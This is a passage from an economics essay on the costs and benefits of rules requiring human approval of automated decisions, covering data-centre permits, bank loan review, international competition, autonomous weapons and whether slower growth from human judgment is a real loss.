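A rule that a person must approve every decision gives people firm control, because nothing happens until somebody agrees. It can also greatly slow growth. Suppose a country has 5,000 data centres, and its officials can approve 500 new ones a year. The number grows by 10% in the first year, but after ten years there are 10,000 and growth is down to 5%. More demand or better construction robots would not raise the number of approvals, though companies would presumably respond by building larger data centres. The limit can also slow other industries that use data centres, whereas a rule that only people may perform at concerts has no such effect.

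The officials could instead approve a standard design once and let companies build it wherever the land is suitable. Approvals would no longer limit growth, but nobody would have considered whether a particular village wanted a data centre next door.

Competition makes slow human review harder to keep. If one bank takes two days to have a person review each loan and another answers in seconds, the first will survive only if enough customers value the review. The experiment with computer games gives little reason to expect that they will. A law requiring every bank to use human review removes the disadvantage within a country, but countries also compete with each other. If one country's economy grows by only 3% a year because its approval rules slow it down, and another's grows by 6% without them, the second doubles in size relative to the first in about 24 years.

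The pressure to automate judgment is stronger in war, because the slower side may lose. In a February CBS interview cited by Madison Mills, Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Criminal courts face little such pressure because criminal trials don't move to countries with faster machine judges, though companies may well take their contract disputes elsewhere.

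Europe's postponement is weak evidence that competition is reducing human oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the delay included protecting Europe's competitiveness, but she considers the changes more cosmetic than real. The delay also gives the EU's standards committee time to explain how companies can comply.

### Is the lost growth a loss?

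When workers take Fridays off, output falls, but that does not mean they are worse off. Similarly, a town could keep its human judges and accept a longer wait for trials without being worse off. GDP includes the judges' salaries but not the value townspeople place on being judged by another person.

Conlon and Schwardmann make a similar point about the people who designed their games. About 81% were at least moderately proud of the result, and 72% were willing to pay for a personal link to their game. If the AI made all the games, buyers would get better ones, and GDP would reflect that improvement but not the designers' loss of pride and enjoyment. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who feared that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. Korinek and Juelfs include this kind of value in their model, where a planner who maximizes total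 welfare phases out work gradually, starting with the workers who are least productive and enjoy their jobs least.

This defence of slower growth is convincing when the people who make the choice also bear its consequences, but often they don't. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every scan that a machine has already read correctly, patients wait longer. Someone who insists on driving when a machine would drive more safely endangers pedestrians as well as himself. Members of a profession also have an obvious interest in laws that reserve work for them, whether or not anyone else wants those laws.

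Where the choice between human and machine judgment affects mainly one person, it would be better to let that person choose than to guess what they prefer. A court could let the parties to a civil case choose between a machine's ruling this week and a human judge's in a year. If nearly everyone chose the machine, a law requiring human judges would be making people wait longer than they thought a human ruling was worth. If most chose to wait, the growth figures would be leaving out something people valued highly. These choices wouldn't settle the question for criminal trials, because the victim and the public also have a stake in who judges.
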